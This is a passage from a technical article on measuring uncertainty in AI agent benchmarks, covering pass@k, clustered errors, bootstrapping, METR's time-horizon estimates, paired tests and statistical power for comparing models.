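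| Benchmark | Tasks × runs | Published margin | Fixed-suite margin | New-task margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Bench (65.1%) | 101 × 5 | ±2.5 | ±1.7 to ±3.1 | ±7.0 to ±8.7 |
| SWE Atlas (43.5%) | 284 × 3 | ±3.3 | ±1.8 to ±2.5 | ±4.5 to ±5.2 |
| sudo L7 (at 50%) | 60 × 3 | ±7.3 to ±12.7 | 0 to ±7.3 | ±7.3 to ±12.7 |

BC-Bench is clearly less precise than SWE Atlas as a measure of performance on new tasks, as one would expect with about a third as many tasks, but the published margins make it look more precise. The SWE Atlas margin is too wide for performance on its own 284 tasks and too narrow for performance on similar new tasks.

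Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls run variation "prediction noise" and task variation "data noise". Wang says Terminal-Bench's intervals are incorrect because they include only prediction noise, and argues that a fixed-suite interval makes sense only when the particular questions themselves matter, as in a driving test with published questions. Wang is right about leaderboards, but this rule is a little too strict because developers also need fixed-suite intervals to check updates.

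Wang also shows that a few overall pass rates give a poor estimate of run variation. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, estimates of the run variance from the five overall scores were about 500 times as variable as estimates from the question-level results. This problem applies to BC-Bench, where the published margins for bug fixing range from about ±1 to ±3 points, and some of the variation in margins between agents is probably chance. The fixed-suite formula above avoids the problem because it uses the results for each task.

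A simple remedy is to report the variation between trials and the variation between tasks side by side. *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (2026) does this for 26 coding tasks with four trials each. One of its agents varied little between trials, solving 11 or 12 tasks in each, but the interval from resampling tasks runs from 7.5 to 15.

### pass@k and pass^k

A confidence interval describes how precisely an average is known. To judge whether a retry is worth the money, or whether an agent that succeeded today will succeed tomorrow, users need two other measures, both of which require repeated runs.

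Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task passes, averaged over tasks. Pass^k, which *τ-bench* (2024) introduced for work such as customer service, is the chance that all $k$ attempts pass. If an agent passed task $i$ in $c_i$ of $K$ runs, the estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\left[1-\frac{\binom{K-c_i}{k}}{\binom{K}{k}}\right],\qquad \text{pass}^k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{K}{k}}$$

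where $\binom{K}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $K$. The formulas go through every such choice and count how often it contains at least one pass, or nothing but passes. Take a task with three passes in five runs, and let $k$ be 2. There are ten pairs of runs. Nine contain at least one pass, so pass@2 is 0.9, and three contain two passes, so pass^2 is 0.3. Simply squaring the pass rate of 0.6 gives 0.36, which is too high on average because it allows the same lucky run to count twice.

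With $k=1$, both measures equal the ordinary pass rate. For larger $k$, they distinguish the two imaginary agents. The erratic agent has a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 3%, while the consistent agent has 50% for both.

Real agents fall in between. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a pass rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5% for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass@5 would have been about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The tasks clearly varied widely in difficulty for this agent, and it would typically fail all five attempts on almost half of them.

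Pass@k suits a user who can make several attempts and recognise a good one, for example by running a reliable set of tests. Without such a check, a correct solution among five attempts is of limited use. Retries on long tasks are also slow and expensive. At the average cost and duration of a run on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, five attempts at one task would cost $54 and take more than seven hours if run one after another.

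Pass^k matters more to someone who wants to hand over a recurring job and stop checking it. Sun and Hansen report only pass^k because, they argue, engineers care whether an agent works when asked. Claude Opus 4.6 in GitHub Copilot passed 65.1% of attempts on their suite but only 50.5% of tasks on all five runs. On SWE Atlas, GPT-5.4's score dropped from 43.5% to 29.2% when it had to pass all three attempts.

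The two measures can also show what kind of improvement an agent has made. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* compares a Qwen model before and after additional training on about 500 business tasks. The model's pass rate rose by 4 to 15 points, depending on the type of business. At pass@5 the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 the two versions scored almost the same. The training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

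Both measures also have uncertainty from tasks and from runs. A new-task interval for either measure uses the new-task formula, with each task's value of the measure in place of $\hat p_i$. Both measures are reliable as predictions only if conditions stay the same. *Bank-World* (2026), which made eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks, notes that pass^k gives the chance of $k$ fresh successes only if the attempts are independent and the agent's configuration does not change. This would not hold if the agent remembered earlier attempts or the provider updated the model.

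## Groups of related tasks and the bootstrap

The new-task formulas treat each task as a separate random draw from a wider population. Many suites break this assumption, because it takes much less work to write ten tasks around one code repository, or from one template, than ten unrelated ones. An agent that cannot get the repository's build system to work will probably fail all ten. The first few results make the rest fairly predictable, so the rest add little information about how the agent would do elsewhere.

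Statisticians call such a group a cluster. Ignoring clusters leaves the pass rate unchanged but makes the interval too narrow, sometimes by a lot.

### Clustered standard errors

Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks, four from each of five repositories. It passes 4, 3, 1, 0 and 0 tasks in the five repositories, so its pass rate is 8 out of 20, or 40%. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of 11.0 percentage points. But seven of the eight passes come from two repositories, and a suite built from five other repositories might have produced a quite different pass rate.

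For questions written in groups, Miller recommends the clustered standard error. It is essentially

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(s_i-\bar s)\Big)^2}$$

where $s_i$ is the result of task $i$, $\bar s$ is the pass rate, and the inner sum covers the tasks in cluster $c$. At a pass rate of 40%, one would expect 1.6 passes per repository. The five repositories differ from that by 2.4, 1.4, −0.6, −1.6 and −1.6. The squares of these differences add up to 13.2, so the standard error is √13.2 / 20, or 18.2 points.

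A quicker estimate needs only the cluster size $m$ and the correlation $\rho$ between results in the same cluster. At $\rho = 0$, one result is no help in predicting another from the same cluster, and at $\rho = 1$ they always agree. Clustering multiplies the variance by the design effect:

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

In the example the variance is 2.75 times the ordinary one, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.58. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of unrelated tasks that would be equally informative, here about seven instead of 20. In large clusters even a mild correlation matters. With ten tasks per repository and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, and 100 tasks are worth about 36 unrelated ones. (Repeated runs of one task are also a cluster, which is why pooling them is a mistake, and so are the checkpoints within a task.)

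Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three question-and-answer benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H include several questions about each passage, and MGSM includes the same math problems in different languages. The last column is a rough estimate based on the design effect and the average cluster size.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Implied correlation |
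|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

The 9,622 questions in DROP provide only about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. Correcting for clustering hardly changes the effective number of questions in RACE-H, because its clusters are small and its questions are only weakly related. The size of the correction is therefore hard to guess without the data.

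Whether a group of tasks counts as a cluster depends on what would change in a new version of the suite. If the new tasks would come from other repositories, the repositories are clusters. A second edition of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench would presumably keep the same nine categories, so treating the categories as clusters would make the benchmark's confidence intervals too wide. If two of its tasks shared a code base, they would still form a cluster.

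### When there are few clusters

The clustered standard error depends on how much the clusters differ from one another. With only a handful of clusters, the estimate of that variation is poor and, on average, too small.

Bowyer and colleagues tested this in a simulation with five questions per cluster and 2, 6, 20 or 60 clusters. On the smaller suites, neither the ordinary nor the clustered intervals had the right coverage. Only a Bayesian model of the clusters did well at every size. The test was hard for the simpler methods because the correlation within a cluster averaged about 0.6. The Bayesian model also had an advantage, as in their test on unrelated questions, because its prior matched the simulation. With mismatched priors, its intervals still generally covered the true rate at least as often as the normal ones.

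A standard correction multiplies the clustered variance by $C/(C-1)$, where $C$ is the number of clusters, and replaces 1.96 with a larger value from Student's t-distribution. For the five repositories, that value is 2.78, and the margin grows from ±36 to ±56 points. The interval is too wide to be useful because five repositories contain very little information about other repositories.

### Three ways to bootstrap

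The bootstrap can also allow for clusters, depending on what the computer redraws. For the 20 tasks in five repositories, there are three main options:

- **Single results.** This is the plain bootstrap, which treats the tasks as unrelated.
- **Whole clusters.** The computer draws five repositories from the five, allowing repeats, and keeps all four results from each. One redraw might contain the first repository twice and the third not at all.
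- **Clusters, then results within them.** It draws five repositories as before, and then draws four results, again allowing repeats, from the four in each.

The standard errors come to 11.0 points for single results, 18.2 for whole clusters and 19.2 for the two-stage version. The whole-cluster version is short to write:

```python
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng()
# clusters: a list of arrays of 0s and 1s, one array per repository
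def redraw():
    picks = rng.integers(len(clusters), size=len(clusters))
    return np.concatenate([clusters[i] for i in picks]).mean()
np.percentile([redraw() for _ in range(10_000)], [2.5, 97.5])
```

The two-stage bootstrap counts some of the variation twice. Chance has already affected each repository's observed pass rate, and redrawing the results within the repository adds the same kind of variation again.

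In 2026, the job site Indeed measured the effect in a simulation of a language model that sorts inputs into four categories and is right 70% of the time. Each of the 200 clusters was one input with five runs, and Indeed repeated the experiment 2,000 times.

| What the computer redraws | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Whole inputs, with all five runs | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
| Inputs, then five runs within each | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
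| Inputs, then one run from each | 100.0% | 12.7 points |

Redrawing whole inputs was clearly the best of these. A normal interval based on the average result for each input did equally well, with 94.7% coverage and the same width. When Indeed replaced the five runs with their most common answer, coverage fell to zero. A majority vote is right more often than a single run, so those intervals estimated a different quantity.

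The simulation differs from agent benchmarks in one important way: the correlation between runs of the same input was only about 0.025. Most of the variation was therefore random variation within clusters, which the two-stage bootstrap counts twice. The two methods give more similar intervals as the correlation rises. With five runs per input, the two-stage interval should be about 31% wider than the whole-cluster one at a correlation of 0.025, 6% wider at 0.5 and less than 1% wider at 0.9. The choice of method hardly matters for an agent that nearly always passes or nearly always fails a given task.

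The other difference is the large number of clusters, 200. Field and Welsh (2007), who worked with far fewer, found that the whole-cluster bootstrap consistently underestimated the variance. In the example with five repositories, the bootstrap gives a standard error of 18.2 points, while the corrected formula gives 20.3. With few clusters, the bootstrap has the same weakness as the clustered standard error.

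### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the bootstrap for a more complicated statistic, the time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it would complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. In March 2026, a METR note described the method and its weak points in detail. The suite had about 230 tasks, grouped into about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks. Agents typically attempted each task eight times, and each run either passed or failed.

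METR fits a curve to each agent's results. For a task that takes a human time $t$, the chance of success is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Each task has a weight of one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks, instead of 16.

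The interval comes from a bootstrap with three stages:

1. Redraw the families, allowing repeats.
2. Redraw the tasks within each chosen family.
3. Redraw the runs of each chosen task.

METR then recalculates the weights, fits the curve again and records the horizon. The result is a new-task interval. Indeed's findings suggest this interval might be too wide, but redrawing the runs probably adds little to its width, because runs of the same task are highly correlated. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the agent always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

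The width of the interval depends heavily on how many tasks are near the agent's horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 moved from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, and the upper limit of its interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, or from about 21 hours to 12. By the square-root rule, a third more tasks should narrow an interval by only about 14%. Most of the narrowing must have come from the added long tasks, because a strong agent passes nearly all the short ones and its results on them give little information about its horizon.

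The improvement did not last. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the width of the interval to the task suite, because the best agents can already complete nearly all of its tasks.

### What METR's interval leaves out

Redrawing tasks and runs does not test the other assumptions behind the estimate, such as the shape of the curve. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon. METR checked this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its results. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to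 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

The formula also assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026) relaxed this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty barely changed across tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

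The human times are uncertain, but METR computes its interval as if they were exact. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Where no human had completed a task, staff estimated its length, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four. Only five of the 31 longest tasks had measured times. The lengths given for the longest tasks are probably too high, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. METR's rough correction for this lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though the true effect could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

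ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by only 14%. But a systematic error, such as using human testers who were consistently slower than typical experts, could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Such an error is more worrying than random noise because adding tasks would not reduce it.

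METR also recalculated the horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. For most models the 50% horizon changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from a few machine-learning research tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. The lower figure is still inside the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the drop may only reflect the influence of a few tasks. If the model had seen the tasks in training, however, its score would be biased, and the bootstrap interval would not account for that bias.

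### Are the intervals too wide to be useful?

Critics have complained that METR's intervals are too wide to separate models that users can easily tell apart, and that its chart cut off the top of the interval for Opus 4.6. METR's staff replied that they were working on longer tasks, which are difficult and expensive to make. They also argued that most of the uncertainty comes from the task suite, which all the models share, so differences between models are generally clearer than the separate intervals suggest.

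In a note for METR, one of the original time-horizon study's main authors had already conceded much of the complaint. The author had "no idea" whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and saw little point in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the last. The author considered the trend over several years the important result.

The evidence largely supports both sides. A single horizon for a leading model is very imprecise, and the omitted errors make it even less precise. The trend is more reliable, because an error that changes every horizon by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate, and such an error is possible because few of the long tasks have measured times.

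In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite described here. On November 20, it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the update includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

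### Hierarchical Bayesian models

Instead of redrawing clusters, researchers can describe them in a statistical model. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a framework and software for this from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. A basic version for task families is

$$\text{passes}_j\sim\text{Binomial}(n_j,p_j),\qquad \log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}=\alpha_j,\qquad \alpha_j\sim\text{Normal}(\mu,\sigma)$$

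Family $j$ has $n_j$ tasks and its own pass rate $p_j$, which the model converts to log-odds because log-odds can take any value. In the model, the families' log-odds follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The software estimates the pass rates, $\mu$, and $\sigma$ together, starting from a prior for $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

Each family's estimated pass rate then also draws on results from the other families, which statisticians call partial pooling. Suppose an agent passes 30% of tasks overall but all three tasks in one small family. That family's results alone would give an estimate of 100%, which is hard to believe from three tasks, while ignoring families would give 30%. With a moderate correlation of 0.25 within families, a simple partial-pooling model estimates about 65%. If the agent passed all the tasks in a family of 12, the estimate would be 86%,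 because more data from the family reduces the pull towards the average.

Luettgau and colleagues say that partial pooling keeps estimates stable with fewer than 20 results per group, where the usual formulas become unreliable. The approach also adapts to unusual data, such as results from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants on which many tasks were either always or never solved. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary reports that a model with extra variation between tasks fitted these results better than a plain binomial model.

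*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares Bayesian models with the whole-cluster bootstrap. On an agent benchmark, the Bayesian estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap estimates. This helps when runs are expensive, but a strong prior can make an estimate stable without making it accurate.

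This approach requires more assumptions. The researcher must decide which tasks belong together and accept that the families are similar enough to share one distribution. When the groups are not known in advance, Llewellyn and Gray propose inferring them from the similarity of the prompts (*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*). NIST found that related models measure uncertainty more efficiently when they are well specified, and that they provide some ways to check their assumptions.

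The prior for $\sigma$ needs particular care, since a few clusters contain little information about how much clusters differ. Luettgau and colleagues compare Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on coding and reasoning, using a prior under which the two pass rates would differ by only a few percentage points. The actual rates were 47% and 84%. The 8,025 answers easily outweighed the prior, but with only five tasks in each group, the same prior would have pulled the two estimates close together.

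Analyses of METR's data show how much such choices can change a result. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* uses a Bayesian model in which tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty. It estimates a leading AI model's 80% time horizon at about five minutes, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suggested the gap came from the treatment of tasks whose human times were only estimates.

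For a plain pass rate on a suite with dozens of clusters, the whole-cluster bootstrap is simpler and needs fewer assumptions than a hierarchical model. The hierarchical model is more useful when clusters are few or very unequal in size, but its users should repeat the analysis with a different prior and publish both results.

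## Telling two agents apart

At the 0.95 cut-off, Grok 4.5 passed 13 of the 46 tasks in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench (Wilson interval 17.3% to 42.5%), and GPT-5.5 passed seven (7.6% to 28.2%). The intervals overlap, but this does not show that the two agents are equally good, or even that the data cannot separate them.

### Why overlapping intervals prove little

Two normal intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the pass rates exceeds both margins added together. That is too strict a requirement, because chance rarely pushes one agent's score far up and the other's far down in the same experiment. If the two results are independent, their variances add, and the standard error of the difference is

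$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2}$$

Suppose each agent's score has a standard error of 5 points. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap until the gap reaches 19.6 points, but any gap above 13.9 points is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, meaning that the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the agents were equally good, is below 0.05.

A difference that is not significant doesn't show that two agents are equal, either. Grok 4.5 leads GPT-5.5 by 13.0 points, with a standard error of 8.5 by this formula, so the interval for its lead runs from −3.6 to 29.7 points. That interval includes both zero and a lead of 29 points. To show that two agents are practically equal, a researcher has to decide in advance the largest gap that counts as negligible, and then show that the whole interval lies within that gap in either direction.

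### Comparing task by task

The formula above treats the two agents as if they had attempted different tasks. In fact they attempted the same 46, and an unusually hard selection would have lowered both scores. Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison, which subtracts one agent's result from the other's on each task and then averages the differences. With $d_i = s_{A,i} - s_{B,i}$ as the difference on task $i$,

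$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(d)}{n}},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(d)=\mathrm{Var}(s_A)+\mathrm{Var}(s_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_A,s_B)$$

The covariance is positive when the agents tend to pass the same tasks, and the more they agree on which tasks are hard, the smaller the standard error. If their results vary equally and have a correlation of $\rho$, pairing multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the standard error as much as doubling the number of tasks would, without any extra runs. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of results from language models on question-and-answer tests. The paired method needed fewer questions in every case, by a median factor of 2.15.

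Pairing removes only the variation from task difficulty that the agents share. Scores still vary randomly from run to run, which a researcher can reduce by averaging several runs per task before subtracting one agent's score from the other's. Both agents must also attempt the same tasks under the same execution conditions and scoring. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that choosing the pairs after seeing the results biases the comparison.

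### Thirteen passes against seven

When each agent has one pass or fail per task, the standard choice is McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that exactly one agent passed. Let $b$ be the number that only agent A passed and $c$ the number that only agent B passed. If the agents are equally good, each of these tasks is equally likely to favor either one. The exact p-value is twice the chance of a split at least as lopsided in the same direction as the observed split between $b$ and $c$, with a maximum of 1.

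Li and colleagues report only totals for each model, so their paper doesn't show which tasks Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5 both passed. The splits below are hypothetical, but each fits the published totals.

| Both passed | Only Grok 4.5 | Only GPT-5.5 | Standard error of the difference | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 0 | 5.0 points | 0.03 |
| 6 | 7 | 1 | 5.8 points | 0.07 |
| 4 | 9 | 3 | 7.3 points | 0.15 |
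| 2 | 11 | 5 | 8.5 points | 0.21 |
| 0 | 13 | 7 | 9.5 points | 0.26 |

If all seven of GPT-5.5's passes are among Grok 4.5's 13, the six tasks that only one agent passed all favor Grok 4.5, and the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.03. If Grok 4.5 alone passed nine tasks and GPT-5.5 alone passed three, the p-value is 0.15. Only the first result is significant, although the totals are the same in both cases. Benchmark authors should therefore publish every agent's result on every task, which takes one small file.

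```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest
binomtest(6, 6).pvalue     # 6 tasks against 0: 0.03
binomtest(9, 12).pvalue    # 9 tasks against 3: 0.15
```

The exact test is safer than the normal formula when the agents disagree on so few tasks. In the first row, dividing the gap by its standard error would give a p-value of 0.009, less than a third of the exact one. (On larger suites the exact test is slightly too cautious. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 questions, it detected real differences about three percentage points less often than the ordinary version.)

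Six tasks is also the smallest gain that can be significant, since five against zero gives a p-value of 0.06. This matters for small suites. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a model further on 1,700 coding tasks, and its passes on SWE-Marathon rose from one to five out of 20. A gain of four tasks cannot be significant in this test, whichever tasks changed. They instead pooled the results from five separate task sets and found a significant improvement overall (p < 0.001). This is good evidence that the training helped in general, but weaker evidence that it helped on the very long tasks in SWE-Marathon.

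Like an unclustered interval, McNemar's test wrongly treats tasks from the same family as independent. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) checks for this by averaging the paired differences within each code repository and counting the repositories in which each agent does better.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment detects a difference of a given size when it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level. With one run per task, a paired comparison then needs about

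$$n\approx 7.85\times\frac{D-\delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

tasks, where $\delta$ is the true gap between the agents and $D$ is the share of tasks that exactly one of them passes. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)².

| True gap | Agents disagree on 12% of tasks | On 25% | On 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2,350 tasks | 4,900 | 7,840 |
| 5 points | 370 | 780 | 1,250 |
| 10 points | 90 | 190 | 310 |

The first column is typical of agents ranked next to each other near the top of SWE-bench Verified, and the second is close to the hypothetical split of nine tasks against three. A large suite of long tasks can detect a 10-point gap, but it can detect a 2-point gap only if the agents agree on nearly every task.

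If two agents disagree on a quarter of 46 tasks, the smallest gap that a researcher can detect 80% of the time is about 19 points. If Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5 really differ by 13 points and disagree on 26% of tasks, a researcher using a new suite of the same size would detect the difference less than half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 110 tasks.

Repeated runs help up to a point. Suppose each agent's chance of passing is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the two agents' chances have a correlation of 0.5. On 46 tasks, the smallest detectable gap is then 27 points with one run per task, 16 with five and 12 with any number of runs. (Miller uses the same assumptions to argue that new benchmarks need at least 1,000 questions, but the calculation contains a slip. Detecting a 3-point gap without run variation takes about 730 questions, not 969.)

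Fewer runs are enough if the comparison only needs to hold for the tasks in the suite. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, detecting a 2-point gap took nine passes through 500 tasks. If results on 46 tasks varied as much from run to run, detecting a 10-point gap would take four passes and detecting a 2-point gap would take 96. At the average price of a run on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, 96 passes would cost about $48,000 per agent.

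Large differences often become clear before an evaluation is finished. Huang and Shen (2026), in *ParEvalLayer*, replayed completed evaluations as if they had stopped early. On three benchmarks, their rule needed 15% to 25% of the tasks to reach the same verdicts as the full data, within the error limits they had set. On SWE-bench Verified, it needed 90%. Matching the full data is a modest goal, though, because the full data may not separate the agents either. A researcher who keeps checking for significance and stops at the first significant result will find too many false differences. In one of Kotawala's examples, correcting for this roughly doubled the number of questions required.

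### Many agents, many comparisons

A leaderboard of 17 models contains 136 pairs. If all the models were equally good, about seven pairs could look significant at the 5% level by luck. The model in first place was also probably luckier than average, which exaggerates its lead.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/136, the next with 0.05/135 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Both methods require stronger evidence, and therefore more tasks. Kotawala calculates that correcting for 40 comparisons roughly doubles the number needed.

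On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, the total passes are enough to show that some models differ. Fourteen models passed three tasks or fewer, and Grok 4.5's lead over each of them is significant when tested alone, regardless of which tasks both models passed. After Holm's correction for all 136 pairs, only Grok 4.5's leads over Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20, which passed no tasks, remain significant. If the researchers had planned from the start to compare only Grok 4.5 with the other 16 models, at least six of its leads would remain significant. Researchers therefore need to choose their comparisons before anyone sees the results.

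### Tiers instead of ranks

Since the difference between neighboring ranks often means little, some researchers group agents into tiers. They go down the list from the top agent and start a new tier whenever an agent is significantly worse than the leader of the current one.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified, using the per-task results published by the benchmark's maintainers. McNemar's test separated none of the 29 neighboring pairs. The top ten entries all solved the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51, so only the remaining 164 of the 500 tasks could tell them apart. Removing tasks that the leaders all solve or all fail spreads out the scores but adds no information, because a paired test already ignores tasks on which two agents agree. On the full SWE-bench test set of 2,294 tasks, where scores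 range from 0.2% to 52.6%, the same test separated 14 of 23 neighboring pairs.

Sorting agents into tiers can be ambiguous, because agent A may be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, while A is clearly better than C. The tiers also depend on how the analysis corrects for multiple comparisons. Liu and colleagues found three tiers of 8, 12 and 10 agents without a correction, but two tiers of 19 and 11 with Holm's correction.

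Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, used a permutation test of all the pairs at once. If the agents were equally good, it would be arbitrary which result on a task belonged to which agent. They therefore shuffled the agents' results within each task, recalculated the paired difference for every pair in units of its standard error, and recorded the largest. Repeating this many times shows how large the biggest difference tends to get by luck alone. An observed difference is significant if it exceeds 95% of these values, and the test is then repeated for the remaining pairs. In simulations with ten equally good agents, this method produced a false split 3% to 6% of the time, compared with 11% to 24% for Holm's method applied only to the comparisons made on the way down the list.

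In September 2024, the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. By September 2026, the top ten spanned 3.6 points and formed a single tier, with no significant difference between any of the 45 pairs. The significance test could detect a gap of about 6.3 points with 80% power, but the largest gap between agents adjacent in the ranking was 1.4 points. Each agent still left at least a fifth of the tasks unsolved, so none was close to the maximum score. The top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also formed a single tier, and the top ten on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, formed two.

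Even the single tier is uncertain. When Dong and colleagues redrew the SWE-bench tasks at random, the top ten split into two tiers 59% of the time. Most entries on such leaderboards also rest on one run per task, so the tiers may change if the agents run again. Dong and colleagues add that errors in the tests exceed the gaps between neighboring entries, and they recommend graded scores. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) avoids sharp boundaries by giving each model a range of plausible ranks.

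A few hundred tasks can still separate agents whose abilities really differ. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) compared eight agents on 265 tasks and corrected for the 28 pairwise comparisons. The top four were indistinguishable from one another, as were the next three, but every other pair differed with a p-value below 0.001. These tiers are more useful to a buyer than eight ranks, because anyone choosing among the top four can decide on price or speed.

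### Fifty-two identical runs

A company that wants an agent for one particular job may care little about other tasks, but it still has to deal with the luck of each run. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured this luck on a single machine-learning task. The agent had to improve a working program that predicts which US flights will leave late. They scored each result on a million flights that the agent never saw, using the AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The original program scored 0.715.

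One study combined three harnesses with two models and ran each of the six agents 52 times under identical settings. The agents' average scores spanned only 0.0095, while a typical agent's own runs had a standard deviation of 0.0107, so a single run's score depended more on luck than on the agent. When two harnesses on the same model were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

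They estimated how many runs a reliable comparison needs using essentially the same formula as Bjarnason and colleagues. Separating the best and worst harness with 80% power takes about 39 runs of each on one model and about 113 on another. They chose which harnesses to compare after seeing the data, which tends to exaggerate the gaps between them, so more runs may be needed.

The experiment could detect larger effects. Switching to a bigger model in the same family raised the average by 0.0091, more than seven standard errors. Even so, a team that ran each model once would have preferred the smaller one 28% of the time.

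### Choosing a result is easier than choosing an agent

Three runs were too few to rank the agents, but Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka got a better program by keeping the best of three. This raised the median score by 0.0081, almost as much as switching to the bigger model did. Keeping the best of ten raised it by 0.0136. Most of the benefit came from avoiding bad runs. With ten attempts, the score rose by 0.024 at the 5th percentile but by only 0.008 at the 95th.

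Choosing among finished programs is easier than ranking the agents that wrote them, because each program can be scored precisely. The error in a score was about a twentieth of the spread between runs, and the programs ranked in almost the same order on the data available for choosing as on the hidden flights. Ranking agents means predicting their average score on future runs, and three past runs are a poor guide to that. The best of three programs may well come from the agent with the lower average.

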